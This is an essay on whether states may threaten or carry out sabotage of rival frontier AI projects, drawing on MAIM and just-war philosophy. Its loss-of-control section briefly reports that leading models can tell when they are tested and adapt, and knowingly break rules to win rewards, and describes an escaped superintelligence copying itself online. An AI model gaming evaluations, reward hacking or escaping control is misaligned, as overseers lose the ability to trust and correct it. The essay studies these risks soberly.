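# The Ethics of Threatening Sabotage to Deter Rival Frontier AI Projects

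## What the proposals threaten, and what has to be judged

A frontier AI project is an effort by a company or a state to build AI more capable than any that exists. Since 2023, several writers on AI and security have argued that states may have to stop some of these projects by force, and some of these writers hope that the prospect of force will be enough to keep rivals from going too far. They have in mind sabotage, which here means deliberately disabling or degrading a rival's AI project by covert, cyber or military means. The best-known proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), dates from March 2025 and is named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

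Whether such a threat can be right is an unusual question in the ethics of war. The targets are mostly computers, many of them owned by private companies, and the people who work on them have attacked nobody. The threatening state wants to prevent a future harm, and experts disagree about whether that harm will occur. If the worst forecasts are right, though, nations could lose their independence, or humanity could lose control over its own affairs. Philosophers have addressed similar problems in the debates about preventive war and nuclear deterrence.

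### Why a state might fear a rival's project

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the paper that introduced MAIM, argues that a state has two things to fear when a rival gets close to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The rival may keep control of the AI and dominate everyone else, or it may lose control of the AI.

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes how the United States could come to dominate other countries. If an American project automated AI research, its systems would design better successors, those would design better ones still, and a small lead would grow into a large one. With a large enough lead, the United States could interfere with other countries' AI work, then outgrow them economically, and finally outmatch them militarily. Strategists call that last position a decisive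 strategic advantage.

Loss of control means that people can no longer stop or correct a powerful AI system. Delaney points out that for China, an American project that ended this way would be no better than one that succeeded, because the AI could disempower both countries. A state can therefore dread both its rival's success and its rival's failure. Domination and loss of control differ morally, however. A government would choose to dominate, and it could in principle promise not to, though Delaney doubts that any promise made beforehand would bind a state that nobody could pressure afterward. A government that loses control has not chosen that outcome, and it endangers its own citizens and every third country as well as its rival.

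Companies that build frontier AI also express the fear of domination. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, calls the prospect of the Chinese Communist Party leading in AI "among the greatest threats to a successful transition". It argues that authoritarian governments have always needed people to watch and punish others, and that powerful AI may remove that need. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, which is a reason to treat its conclusion with some care, but the argument about enforcers can be judged on its own merits.

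Not everyone shares the fear. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by the Asian security analyst Jacob Stokes, considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), a lower bar than superintelligence that requires AI to match humans on a wide variety of tasks. Stokes argues that a state that built AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and power, and might sometimes fail. Advocates of a restrained American foreign policy go further. In CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, they hold that China's pursuit of AI dominance "is not an existential threat", since American nuclear weapons keep the United States secure whoever leads in AI. Delaney lists a similar consideration, that even an early superintelligence would struggle to disable every warhead an adversary owns, and dozens might survive for use in retaliation.

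Delaney nonetheless estimates a chance of about 70 percent that China will come to expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence. That estimate is about what the Chinese government will believe, and the belief could be mistaken. If it is, the fear explains the threat but may do little to justify it.

### MAIM and its ladder

Under MAIM, the great powers, in practice the United States and China, are each ready to sabotage the other's project if it becomes a bid for dominance. Each therefore deters the other and is also deterred, because it can expect sabotage if it pursues its own most dangerous work.

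Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible responses as an escalation ladder, a ranked series of hostile steps:

- Espionage comes at the bottom. It damages nothing, and it tells a state what its rival is building.
- Covert sabotage is secret interference, which the victim may take for an accident or be unable to pin on anyone.
- Overt cyberattack disables systems through computer networks, without concealment.
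- Above it come physical strikes on data centers, the buildings that house the computers on which developers train and run AI.
- Broader hostilities, at the top, reach things that have nothing to do with AI.

A state starts up the escalation ladder when a rival crosses a red line, which is conduct that the state says will bring the threatened response. One example from Hendrycks is a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research, which he thinks would take months to produce a superintelligence and would be visible in the meantime. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, gives two reasons for having a ladder in its analysis *Refining MAIM* (2025). Starting with small measures gives the rival a chance to back down, and it lets a state that does not know whether small measures work find out before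 it tries large ones.

This ladder mixes two kinds of deterrence. Deterrence by denial discourages an act by threatening to make it fail, as a bicycle lock does with theft. Deterrence by punishment discourages an act by threatening harm afterward, as a fine does. Covert sabotage, cyberattacks and strikes on data centers are denial, because they target the project that the threatening state wants to stop. Broader hostilities, as MIRI notes, cross into punishment.

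MIRI reports that strategists often consider denial more stable than punishment and less likely to escalate. But denial can still kill people, because it includes missile strikes on data centers with workers inside as well as cyberattacks that hurt no one.

Denial may also not be enough. MIRI argues that sabotage would probably delay a project without ending it, because developers can restore an earlier saved version of corrupted work, and attacks on equipment spread over many sites are unlikely to reach all of it. MIRI also describes tabletop exercises, which it admits are a small sample, in which the American and Chinese players regularly sabotaged each other's projects and both projects carried on more slowly. If denial only delays a project whose prize is world dominance, a determined government may accept the delay. The deterring state would then have to threaten something worse to be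 taken seriously, moving from denial toward punishment. Anyone asked to approve the milder threats ought to know about this pressure to escalate.

### A forecast or a recommendation

Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM mainly as a description of a dynamic that already exists. They write that it "already describes the strategic picture" and calls for no new doctrine of attack. They also think that strikes on data centers are "likely unnecessary", so it is a misreading to treat the paper as a demand for air raids. But they advise states to improve their ability to mount cyberattacks on rival projects. A state that builds up the means of sabotage so that its rival will worry about them is making a threat, even if it hopes never to carry it out.

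Delaney separates the two claims. Descriptive MAIM is the forecast that the United States will not develop superintelligence on its own, because Chinese threats or attacks will prevent it. Normative MAIM is the recommendation that people of goodwill help bring about a path on which both countries advance slowly together under the continuing threat of sabotage, because this is the safest of the likely paths. Delaney finds both claims in *Superintelligence Strategy* and thinks critics have confused them.

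The forecast rests on three estimates: a 70 percent chance that China comes to expect near-total disempowerment, a 60 percent chance that it then attacks American AI development and delays it by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States then backs down rather than risk a world war. Each of the last two figures is conditional on the steps before it, so the chance of all three is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 0.25. These are one researcher's judgments, and the result is as uncertain as they are. Still, the most careful statement of the forecast gives this outcome only a one-in-four chance, which is hard to reconcile with describing MAIM as the state of affairs we already live in.

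Game theory gives the forecast some support. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, begins by modeling the race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma. In such a game, each player does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither did. Root finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium, even though mutual cooperation brings the highest economic growth. This may be sound as a prediction about self-interested players, but it doesn't show that sabotage is permissible. If anything, it counts against encouraging sabotage, since both players end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

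For the recommendation Delaney compares three outcomes. MAIM may escalate into nuclear war. It may succeed, and bring a long joint slowdown. Or China may never carry out any sabotage, and the United States races ahead alone. The value of the second outcome is the chance of solving alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people want of them) given the extra time, multiplied by the value of a future shared with China. The value of the third is the chance of solving alignment without the extra time, multiplied by the value of a future that the United States dominates. Let *q* be the chance that MAIM ends in nuclear war, a figure that Delaney leaves open, and *N* the (very negative) value of that war. Let *p* and *r* be the chances of solving alignment with and without the slowdown, and *S* and *D* the values of the shared and the dominated future. Leaving aside milder outcomes such as a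 limited war, MAIM is the better bet if

*qN* + (1 − *q*)*pS* > *rD*.

People can disagree about every part of this, and Delaney acknowledges disagreement over how bad nuclear war would be, how likely alignment is to succeed and how much a shared future is worth. Different answers can lead to opposite policies. Someone who prefers MAIM to a race might put data centers in remote places and deliberately stop short of the strongest cybersecurity, so that rivals can monitor the work and sabotage it without missiles. Someone who prefers a race would harden the data centers and threaten severe retaliation.

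This kind of comparison adds up only outcomes. It includes the harm to a technician in the data center but leaves out that the technician may have done nothing to deserve it. A large part of judging the proposals is deciding whether that omission matters.

### From an op-ed to a scenario exercise

The idea of using force against AI projects is older than MAIM. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI long known for warning that superintelligence could kill everyone, called in *TIME* magazine for an international moratorium on frontier AI development. If a country outside the agreement violated it, he wrote, the signatories should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" (as quoted by MIRI). In his proposal, and in a later draft treaty, states would first reach an agreement and then enforce it by force. Under MAIM, rivals would make threats without a prior agreement,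 and its backers hope the threats will lead to one.

Stokes's report of August 27, 2026 brought the subject to a much wider public. Stokes helps run Indo-Pacific security work at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, and was a national security official under President Obama. Without taking a position on whether AGI will arrive, Stokes posits a world in which it is imminent or already exists and considers what the United States should do there. The nine recommendations include diplomatic channels with China, better ways to track progress toward AGI, preparations to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first, and "a scenario exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene". In a scenario exercise, officials work through an imagined crisis on paper.

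The headlines were less restrained. TechRadar ran the starkest, *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* (Collins, 2026), and attributed the sentiment to a former Obama official. *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (OECD, 2026) was nearly as stark, though it is an AI-written entry in a public monitor of AI incidents and carries a warning that it is not the OECD's official view. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) was more accurate, because "consider" is roughly right.

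The body of the report goes further than the line about an exercise. Wilkins quotes Stokes writing that a state behind in the race could try to sabotage the leader's systems by infiltration or cyberattack, and that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". The report also lists strikes on data centers. *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, a French news article, quotes the report as calling strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. According to 蕃新聞's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026), a news item from Taiwan, Stokes told an online event in early September that American agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need before deciding on extreme measures, and conceded that such measures could draw the United States and China into all-out war. Stokes wants the government to study strikes,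 but warns against them and does not recommend carrying them out, so the word "proposes" is misleading, and "bomb" is wrong.

A superpower that rehearses an attack and lets it be known sends its rival a signal. According to 蕃新聞, Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, responded to the report by urging China to treat any strike on its data centers as a declaration of war and to retaliate against American bases in the region and the American mainland. He also called for a stronger nuclear arsenal, adding that he did not want a war and that only the certainty of terrible consequences would prevent one. This is deterrence by punishment, though no American government had made the threat he wanted to deter. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, objected that attacking data centers because China might use them for AGI would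 be extremely reckless between two nuclear powers. Meanwhile, the two governments were preparing their first formal talks on AI safety.

The case for sabotage also depends on what level of AI would trigger it. MAIM concerns bids for dominance through superintelligence, while Stokes's exercise concerns AGI, which Stokes thinks would not automatically give anyone dominance. An argument based on the danger of superintelligence does not necessarily justify sabotage to stop AGI, and a government that uses it for that purpose should explain why it applies.

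### The terms of the moral argument

Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "preventive sabotage". In its technical sense, preventive force is used against a danger that someone expects but that is not imminent, while preemptive force is used against an attack that is about to happen. A woman who knocks a bottle out of a man's hand as he swings it at her acts preemptively. If she breaks into his house and smashes his bottles because she thinks he will attack her next year, she acts preventively. Most people find the first act easy to excuse and the second hard. Nearly all the sabotage on the ladder resembles the second, since states would have to act before anyone has built the superintelligence, let alone used it.

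In this debate, being liable means having lost, through one's own conduct, the right not to be harmed in a certain way, rather than owing damages. The man with the bottle is liable to a hard shove, but not to having his house burned down. The bartender behind him is not liable, so whoever shoves the bartender wrongs him. When Hendrycks and colleagues call a rival's project an "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance", the word "aggressive" implies liability to force, because aggressors are the standard example of people who are liable to it. But it takes an argument, not just the label, to show that engineers who train a model, or the government that pays them, have done anything comparable.

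Discrimination forbids attacks on people or things that are not legitimate targets. The police may not arrest everyone in an apartment building to be sure of catching a burglar who lives there. Proportionality requires that the harm done not be excessive relative to the harm averted. A shopkeeper may grab a shoplifter but may not shoot him, even if shooting is the only way to recover the goods.

An act of sabotage can pass one of these tests and fail another. Covert interference that ruins months of computation without injuring anyone looks proportionate if the danger is real, but it may still wrong the project's owners if they have done nothing to forfeit their property. A strike on a project whose leaders are liable may be disproportionate if it carries a serious risk of nuclear war.

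### Three questions, in order

The best way to judge a particular threat is to ask first whether the threatened sabotage would be permissible if the rival crossed the red line. If it would be, the threat needs much less defense, though a threat can do harm that the act would not, for instance by frightening a rival into racing faster.

Even if the sabotage would be wrong, threatening it might not be, because a threat that works is never carried out. A government might threaten something terrible, sincerely or as a bluff, and so prevent both the terrible act and the disaster it feared. Philosophers of nuclear deterrence have long disagreed about whether such threats are permissible. That question arises only once there is reason to condemn the threatened act, so the sabotage itself has to be judged first.

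Answering both questions may still leave doubt, and governments cannot suspend policy until philosophers agree. The last question is therefore whether, and on what conditions, a state may keep a morally doubtful threat in place for a limited time while it looks for something better.

None of the three questions has a single answer for MAIM as a whole, so each has to be answered for a particular rung of the escalation ladder, a particular project and a particular red line. A state may be entitled to interfere quietly with a rival's computers without being entitled to bomb them. A threat may be defensible against an uncontrolled bid for superintelligence but not against a company building a somewhat better model.

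## Whether a project that has attacked no one may be disabled by force

Sabotaging a frontier AI project is harder to justify than fighting off an attacker, because building an AI system is not an attack. The sabotage would be preventive force, and the harm it is meant to avert may depend on decisions that nobody has made yet.

Much of the philosophy on this kind of force dates from the years around the Iraq war of 2003. The Bush administration had announced in September 2002 that the United States would act against some threats before they became imminent, and philosophers asked whether such a policy could be right. They had weapons programs and hostile armies in mind, so their arguments need some adjustment to apply to a data center.

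### How grave a threat has to be

Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars*, the usual starting point for this debate, holds that a state may not attack merely because a rival might become dangerous, since the soldiers it would kill have so far done only what soldiers are entitled to do. But Walzer also thinks it too strict to make a state wait until an attack is imminent. He would permit it to strike first against a "sufficient threat", which means that the rival plainly intends to do harm, that it is preparing actively enough to make that intention dangerous, and that waiting would greatly increase the risk.

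Walzer's example is the Six Day War of 1967. That May, Egypt massed troops in the Sinai, expelled the United Nations force there and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. Its president, Nasser, said that if war came, the goal would be to destroy Israel. Walzer doubts that Egypt meant to attack first. But Egypt could keep its professional army on the border indefinitely, while Israel depended on reservists who could not stay in uniform for long. Walzer concludes that Israel was entitled to strike first, as it did on June 5.

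He is equally definite that boasting by political leaders does not count. Neither does the military buildup of an ordinary arms race, with one exception that matters for AI: a buildup that breaks a limit the parties have agreed on, formally or tacitly.

An obvious objection is that the test is loose. Walzer's general formula allows force when holding back would "seriously risk" a state's territory or independence, and a frightened government will find nearly any risk serious. Walzer concedes that this wording leaves a lot to judgment. He replies that leaders make such judgments anyway, and that the rest of us weigh them by standards such as his instead of condemning them all alike.

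Vergara, in *Rethinking Preemption and Prevention*, argues that the timing of a threat should not matter. He imagines one state facing a 5 percent chance of attack in three days, and another facing a 95 percent chance of attack in ten years, which it can repel only by striking now. If imminence were the test, only the first state could use force, which seems backward. Vergara therefore makes certainty the test and rejects force against uncertain threats. On this view, the fact that superintelligence may be years away is no objection to sabotage, but uncertainty about the threat is, and that objection is harder to answer. Dipert (2006), in *Preventive War and the Epistemological Dimension of the Morality of War*, puts the question of how sure a state has to be at the center of the debate.

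### A rule that every state could use

Any rule that permits preventive force also permits one's enemies to use it. Luban (2004), in *Preventive War*, judges such rules by what would happen if most states followed them most of the time. He therefore rejects a general rule letting states start a war now to avoid a worse one later. He argues that it would allow too many wars and make the decision to fight depend on forecasts that reasonable people dispute and that fear can distort. Governments could also abuse the rule, and even those that applied it honestly would become threats to each other.

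Shue (2005), in *Preemption, Prevention and Predation*, works through the last of these effects, which Thomas Schelling had described during the Cold War. Suppose two rivals live under a firm rule against striking first. Each has little reason to expect an attack, so each can wait, and its waiting makes the other safer still. Now suppose that both may strike preventively. Each has good reason to fear that the other will strike out of fear, and they may end up attacking each other in what each can honestly call self-defense. Shue, with certain terrorists in mind, makes an exception for enemies who are set on destroying us whatever we do, since restraint does not calm them. The exception would not cover a government that builds AI partly because it fears its rival's AI.

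Luban allows some preventive force. Using Nazi Germany in the 1930s as his model, he permits it against rogue states, which have a militarist outlook, an ideology that approves of violence, a record of acting on that ideology and a growing ability to threaten others. He thinks an attack by such a state is likely enough to justify force even when it is not imminent. He would let only the likely victim use this force, not third parties.

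If the chance of attack in any one year is *p*, the chance of at least one attack within *N* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. With *p* at 10 percent, that chance passes 80 percent after a little over 15 years. Luban does not count an attack that is "likely" in this sense as imminent, because a 10 percent yearly chance suggests that the rival does not intend to attack and would do so only by accident or after a change of mind. He wants evidence of the rival's actual policy and aims, but forecasts about AI often add up small chances over many years instead.

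Luban also excludes threats to a country's prosperity. If they counted, he argues, Japan would have been justified in attacking Pearl Harbor, since the American navy could have cut off the imports Japan's economy depended on. He resists counting every grave danger regardless of its source, because then a country that chose to emit large amounts of greenhouse gas would become a legitimate target.

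Supporters of preventive war can object that Luban has not shown that his rule would save lives. They argue that small early wars avert large later ones, as an early attack on Hitler might have done, so a permissive rule could reduce total deaths. Luban answers that nobody can test this by experiment. He finds the historical record discouraging, because European states fought whenever they thought it was in their interest. He also distrusts any theory that would justify the attack on Pearl Harbor.

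Buchanan and Keohane (2004), in *The Preventive Use of Force*, want to allow some preventive force without letting each state decide for itself when to use it. Starting from the basic rights of all people, they conclude that preventive war can be justified only within an institution whose rules hold states accountable. The rules would bind states that want to block the use of force as well as those that want to use it, because people can also die because of inaction. No existing institution can hold the United States or China to account, so on a strict reading the proposal forbids all sabotage between them. Its defenders could reply that a government without an impartial judge can still publish its evidence and commit in advance to paying compensation if it is wrong. These steps would help, but the government would still be judging its own case, which the proposal was meant to prevent.

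### What the target has done

A good rule for states may still be unfair to the people it lets them attack. This is McMahan's main concern in *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*. He begins with a case in which killing in advance seems right. You have an illness that will completely paralyze you in about a week. An old enemy tells you that he will kill you while you are helpless, and you find the detailed plan in his diary. The police do not believe you, and you have nowhere else to go. McMahan thinks you may kill him now.

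McMahan considers a five-year-old whose genes make it more than 99 percent certain that he will become a serial killer. Perhaps we may lock him away for life, but McMahan says that doing so would wrong him and we would owe him compensation, because he has done nothing to lose his rights. The child is at least as dangerous as the man with the diary, but only the man is responsible for the danger he poses.

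On McMahan's view, people become liable to force by being morally responsible for an unjust threat, which can happen well before an attack. A violent man who holds his wife captive may be liable to be killed, even if the captivity will last only two days, because it also makes him much more likely to murder her. McMahan says that Iraq might similarly have been liable in 2003 if it had possessed the weapons the Bush administration described, since the 1991 ceasefire forbade them. Planning an attack can also create liability, and his example is Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor, which Israel bombed in 1981. An official Baghdad newspaper had said that the reactor was for use against "the Zionist enemy", and bombing it once it was running would have released radioactive material. Most controversially, McMahan thinks that merely forming the intention to kill someone who will be defenseless can be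 enough to make a person liable.

He still concludes that preventive war is almost never justified in practice. A state has many leaders with conflicting aims, so its intentions are much harder to determine than intentions written in a diary. And most of the people a preventive war kills are soldiers who know nothing about the plans.

David Rodin, an Oxford philosopher of war, draws the line closer to an actual attack. In Gildea's 2026 interview *What Counts as a War of Self-Defence?*, he starts from the idea that people have equal rights not to be harmed, and that someone must upset this balance by doing wrong before another person may use defensive force against them. The length of time before the harm does not matter in itself. If a man pulls the lever of a machine that will kill you in a year, you may act at once. But suppose Rodin is having an affair with the wife of a jealous and violent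 man, and sees the husband leafing through papers that include a letter revealing it. Even if Rodin is almost sure that the husband will turn murderous when he finds the letter, he may not kill the husband yet, because the husband has only looked through some papers.

Rodin also argues against treating hostile plans and preparations as the wrong that permits self-defense. A state with a declared policy of preventive attack has hostile plans and preparations of its own. If such plans and preparations are wrongful enough to justify force, its rival may attack it first. Rodin calls this the conspiracy paradox. It seems to apply to MAIM, since each side openly prepares to sabotage the other.

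McMahan can reply that only an unjust threat makes anyone liable, and that a plan to stop an unjust attack is not unjust. Police officers preparing to raid a kidnapper's house do not give the kidnapper a right to shoot first. Rodin answers that when two old rivals arm out of fear of each other, there may be no clear moment when either began the wrong, and each will cast itself as the police. This seems right about the United States and China as long as what they fear is domination by the other, but less clearly right if one of them is endangering the whole world.

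### Fear of domination

In *War as Self-Defense*, McMahan (2004) argues that lethal force may be a proportionate response to a bloodless takeover. He is replying to Rodin, who once claimed that killing is out of proportion to aggression that puts no lives at immediate risk. McMahan argues that people may kill to prevent enslavement or kidnapping, and that a nation's control over its common life matters to so many people that force may be proportionate even if no single person's share of it would justify a killing. If McMahan is right, the permanent loss of a whole country's independence is serious enough for lethal force to be proportionate.

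The weakness of the argument from domination is that the rival may never decide to dominate anyone. Its present leaders may not have decided to, and the leaders who would may not be in office yet. Until someone does, the government is in the position of the jealous husband with the papers. Rodin says explicitly that neither an expected shift in the balance of power nor a new capability that might tempt a state to attack is enough.

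On present evidence, Walzer's test does not justify force either. The United States and China are both preparing in earnest, and waiting may well magnify the risk, but neither has shown a manifest intent to injure. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. American rhetoric is more aggressive. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and President Trump has declared that whoever wins AI wins. If such talk showed an intent to injure, China would have a stronger case for sabotaging American projects than the United States has for sabotaging Chinese ones. Walzer would probably regard it as boasting, since a government can want to win a race without wanting to subjugate the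 loser.

Luban's restricted rule does not do much to justify sabotage either. It applies only to rogue states, and each superpower will be tempted to call the other a rogue state. It also excludes economic threats. On the path to dominance that Delaney describes, the leading country outgrows the others economically before it surpasses them militarily, and Luban's rule would not permit an attack on it simply for growing.

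A wrongful act by the rival would change the verdict, most plausibly the breach of an agreed limit. Suppose that both governments had promised not to run fully automated AI research. A secret violation would be an offense in itself. It would also be both evidence of bad intentions and a step toward the feared domination, the combination McMahan looks for, and it would fall under Walzer's exception for arms races. A red line that one state merely announces does not have this effect, because nobody becomes liable to force by ignoring a demand he had no duty to obey. That is a serious problem for MAIM, under which rivals threaten each other without a prior agreement. A treaty would solve it only for the countries that had joined, so the problem also affects Yudkowsky's proposal to enforce a moratorium against outsiders. Walzer's exception does include limits accepted "tacitly", so if both governments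 had stayed below some level of automation for years, each could reasonably treat the other's sudden departure from it as a breach.

A project's plans can matter as well. A project designed to disable the other side's nuclear forces would be much like the case of the enemy's diary, and McMahan's argument would apply even without an agreement.

### Loss of control

Loss of control can cause harm without anyone deciding to attack. If a developer starts automated research that produces an AI nobody can stop, people may die because of what the developer has already done. The developer resembles Rodin's man at the lever, except that nobody knows whether the machine will kill anyone, and the developer hopes it won't.

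McMahan's examples mostly involve people who may later attack on purpose, but his principle does not obviously require malice. The man with the diary is liable because he is responsible for your greatly increased risk of being unjustly killed, and a person can be responsible for such a risk without wanting the death. Suppose a man who likes his neighbors makes fireworks in the basement of the apartment building where they all sleep. If there is a real chance that he will burn the building down, and he knows it and refuses to stop, the neighbors may break in and soak the powder. They may do so even though he has accepted the risk for himself, because he cannot accept it on their behalf.

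The man with the fireworks might answer that his neighbors enjoy them. The AI developer has a stronger reply, since a safe superintelligence could bring outsiders enormous benefits, including cures for diseases that now kill them. Those benefits give people a reason to agree to the risk, but they do not replace their agreement. A surgeon may not operate on a competent adult against her will, even if the operation would probably do her good.

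Luban's greenhouse-gas example is a more serious objection. If a state may use force against anything that endangers outsiders without their consent, it may attack countries with coal plants, and perhaps those with careless virus laboratories. A defender of sabotage needs to show that AI is different. Emissions come from every country and do their damage gradually, so there is time to negotiate, and stopping one emitter achieves little. A loss of control could begin with a single identifiable project and might be irreversible. Rendall and colleagues point out that an escaped superintelligence could copy itself across the internet, so people could stop it only before it became superintelligent, much as Israel believed it could bomb Osirak only before the reactor was running. These differences would support a narrow exception for irreversible catastrophes that have few sources. Even so, a government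 that wants to hobble a competitor will be tempted to use the exception as a pretext.

People disagree about whether AI projects impose so grave a risk. Rendall and colleagues report that in a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, 40 percent of the AI researchers thought power-seeking AI was at least as likely as not to emerge by 2043. Such a system would not necessarily cause extinction, since people might catch and correct it. The survey's median estimate for when AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks was 2047, which already looks late. Many now expect such AI within a decade, and a few say it has arrived.

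The laboratories' own documents give some grounds for worry. Rendall and colleagues cite OpenAI's safety report on its GPT-6 Astra model among the evidence that leading systems can frequently tell when they are being tested, and sometimes adapt their behavior. They also cite OpenAI's August 2026 report on a hacking incident involving the model-hosting company Hugging Face as evidence that AIs knowingly break rules to get the rewards that training has taught them to seek. Some heads of laboratories want to go faster regardless. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that month that it was important to accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals.

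The political scientist James Fearon, a skeptic, asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that being hard to conceive of does not make a threat improbable, and give the example of viruses before modern medicine. They also quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that the risk is large or that there is none. Evidence since then has made the risk harder to dismiss, but there is still no agreed estimate of its probability.

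McMahan does not say how large a risk must be before force is permissible, only that it must be high enough for the force to be proportionate. Multiplying the size of the harm by its probability does not settle the question. With about eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone comes to 8,000 expected deaths, and if that were enough to justify force, any government could bomb any laboratory on a hunch. Vergara's 5 percent example would be too restrictive if applied to AI, because it concerns an ordinary attack, and a 5 percent chance of human extinction is far worse than a 5 percent chance of a border war.

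It is better to ask how much risk a developer may impose on people who have not agreed to it. No government would license a power plant that had a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the country. A project that, on good evidence, has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone on Earth therefore far exceeds the limit, and its owners have little ground to object if someone corrupts their files. Killing people to stop the project would require a much higher risk to justify, and the justification would also depend on who would be killed.

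The leaders who approve such a project, knowing the danger, bear the most responsibility. Engineers are a harder case. McMahan finds that even if soldiers who have not yet received any orders are liable simply because they enlisted, the liability of many is very low. A senior AI engineer has done more than such a soldier, because her work itself creates the danger. But she may sincerely believe that her project is safe, or at least safer than the rival's, and her own contribution may be small. Her role might make her liable to lose years of work, but it is hard to see how it could make her liable to be killed. The cleaners and electricians in the data center are not liable to any harm. McMahan rejects the idea that a state is an agent like a person, so if we call a state liable, we should mean that its officials have no valid complaint when a rival breaks into its networks or wrecks its machines.

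### When the threatening state runs the same risk

The states best able to sabotage a frontier AI project mostly have frontier AI projects of their own. McMahan describes a similar problem with the 2003 Iraq war. The Bush administration justified the war by pointing to Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction, history of aggression and threatening rhetoric, and critics replied that the United States had all three. If a reckless AI project makes a country liable to sabotage, the United States and China may both be liable, including to sabotage by other countries. Luban hoped to limit preventive force by allowing only the likely victim to use it, but an uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten every country, so every country would qualify.

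The charge of hypocrisy does not show that a state with a dangerous AI project of its own must leave a rival's alone. A drunk driver who sees another drunk driver heading for a crowd may block his way, even though he is a hypocrite, because the people in the crowd are better off if he does.

It is less certain that sabotage would leave outsiders better off. Suppose two projects each have an independent 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. If both go ahead, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 19 percent (1 − 0.9²), and permanently stopping one project lowers it to 10 percent. But suppose the first project to build superintelligence will shut the other down, so that only one ever runs the risk. The chance of catastrophe is then 10 percent with or without sabotage, and sabotage only affects which project runs that risk. To claim that it is protecting the world, the saboteur would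 have to show that its own project is safer, or that it will use the time it gains to make it safer.

A government considering sabotage can also first stop its own project, or offer to stop if its rival does. Rendall and colleagues urge the United States to work on AI safety both alone and with others, and to avoid provoking a race. If a government rejects a mutual limit that both sides could verify, and then sabotages its rival for endangering humanity, it is claiming an exclusive right to endanger humanity, which nothing in McMahan's account of liability would give it.

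## How sure the threatening state must be

A government that has halted its own frontier AI project can still be wrong about its rival's. It has to decide from intercepted messages, satellite pictures and analysts' guesses, and by the time the superintelligence is obvious, it is too late to act. Dipert thinks the possibility of error explains most of what people dislike about preventive war.

Dipert asks us to imagine a nation that knows, with the certainty of a mathematical proof, that another country will attack it in two years. Only striking first will stop the attack, and far fewer people will die if the nation strikes now than if it waits. Dipert concludes that it may strike and probably ought to. If he is right, real preventive wars trouble people because nobody has such knowledge. He explains the traditional requirement that an attack be imminent in the same way. A state that waits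 usually learns more and corrects some of its mistakes, so a state that attacks years ahead gives up evidence it could have gathered by waiting.

A government must show that the people it harms are liable, as well as meet a standard of evidence, because certainty cannot be all that matters. McMahan's five-year-old keeps his rights even though he is almost sure to become a killer.

### The standard of evidence

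Dipert calls his standard an epistemic threshold, meaning the least evidence that can justify an attack. A government must have strong evidence about its enemy's intentions, belligerence, and present and future weapons, and feeling sure does not count as evidence. It must also have made a reasonable effort to find contrary evidence and found nothing substantial. It needs grounds for trusting its sources, meaning that the same satellites, informants or methods have usually been right before. The threat should then be "all but certain", as "somewhat likely" is never enough.

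Dipert also offers a rough formula. The case for war, *J*, grows with the probability of the enemy's attack (*P*), the harm it would do (*H*) and the danger of waiting (*W*):

*J* ∝ *P* × *H* × *W*,

provided that each of the three is above some minimum. Without the minimum, a government could justify a war against a nearly imaginary threat by imagining one that was terrible enough.

Luban had said that nobody could test a rule for preventive war by experiment, and Dipert tried to get around this with computer simulations of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Some of the simulated players mostly attacked in retaliation. Others also struck first when they expected an attack, sometimes mistakenly. The preventive players often did better, and with some settings the two sides together suffered less destruction. But when much more than 10 percent of the preventive attacks were mistaken, total destruction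 rose. Dipert takes this as a hint that the threshold for acceptable preventive attacks is about 90 percent accuracy. It is only a hint, because the figure was highly sensitive to the payoffs he chose, and because the loser of a nuclear war may not survive to play another round.

The formula has no term for the harm that the response does, although Dipert says elsewhere that the threshold depends partly on keeping deaths low. That harm should count for a lot. A court will order a man to pay a debt if he more likely than not owes it, but it will not imprison him unless his guilt is beyond reasonable doubt, because it can return money taken by mistake but not years spent in prison. A government that corrupts the files of a harmless project sets the owners back some months, and it can compensate them. If it fires missiles at a harmless data center, it kills people for nothing and perhaps starts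 a war. Reasonable suspicion may be enough for spying, which damages nothing, but cyber sabotage needs much better evidence, and a strike needs better evidence still.

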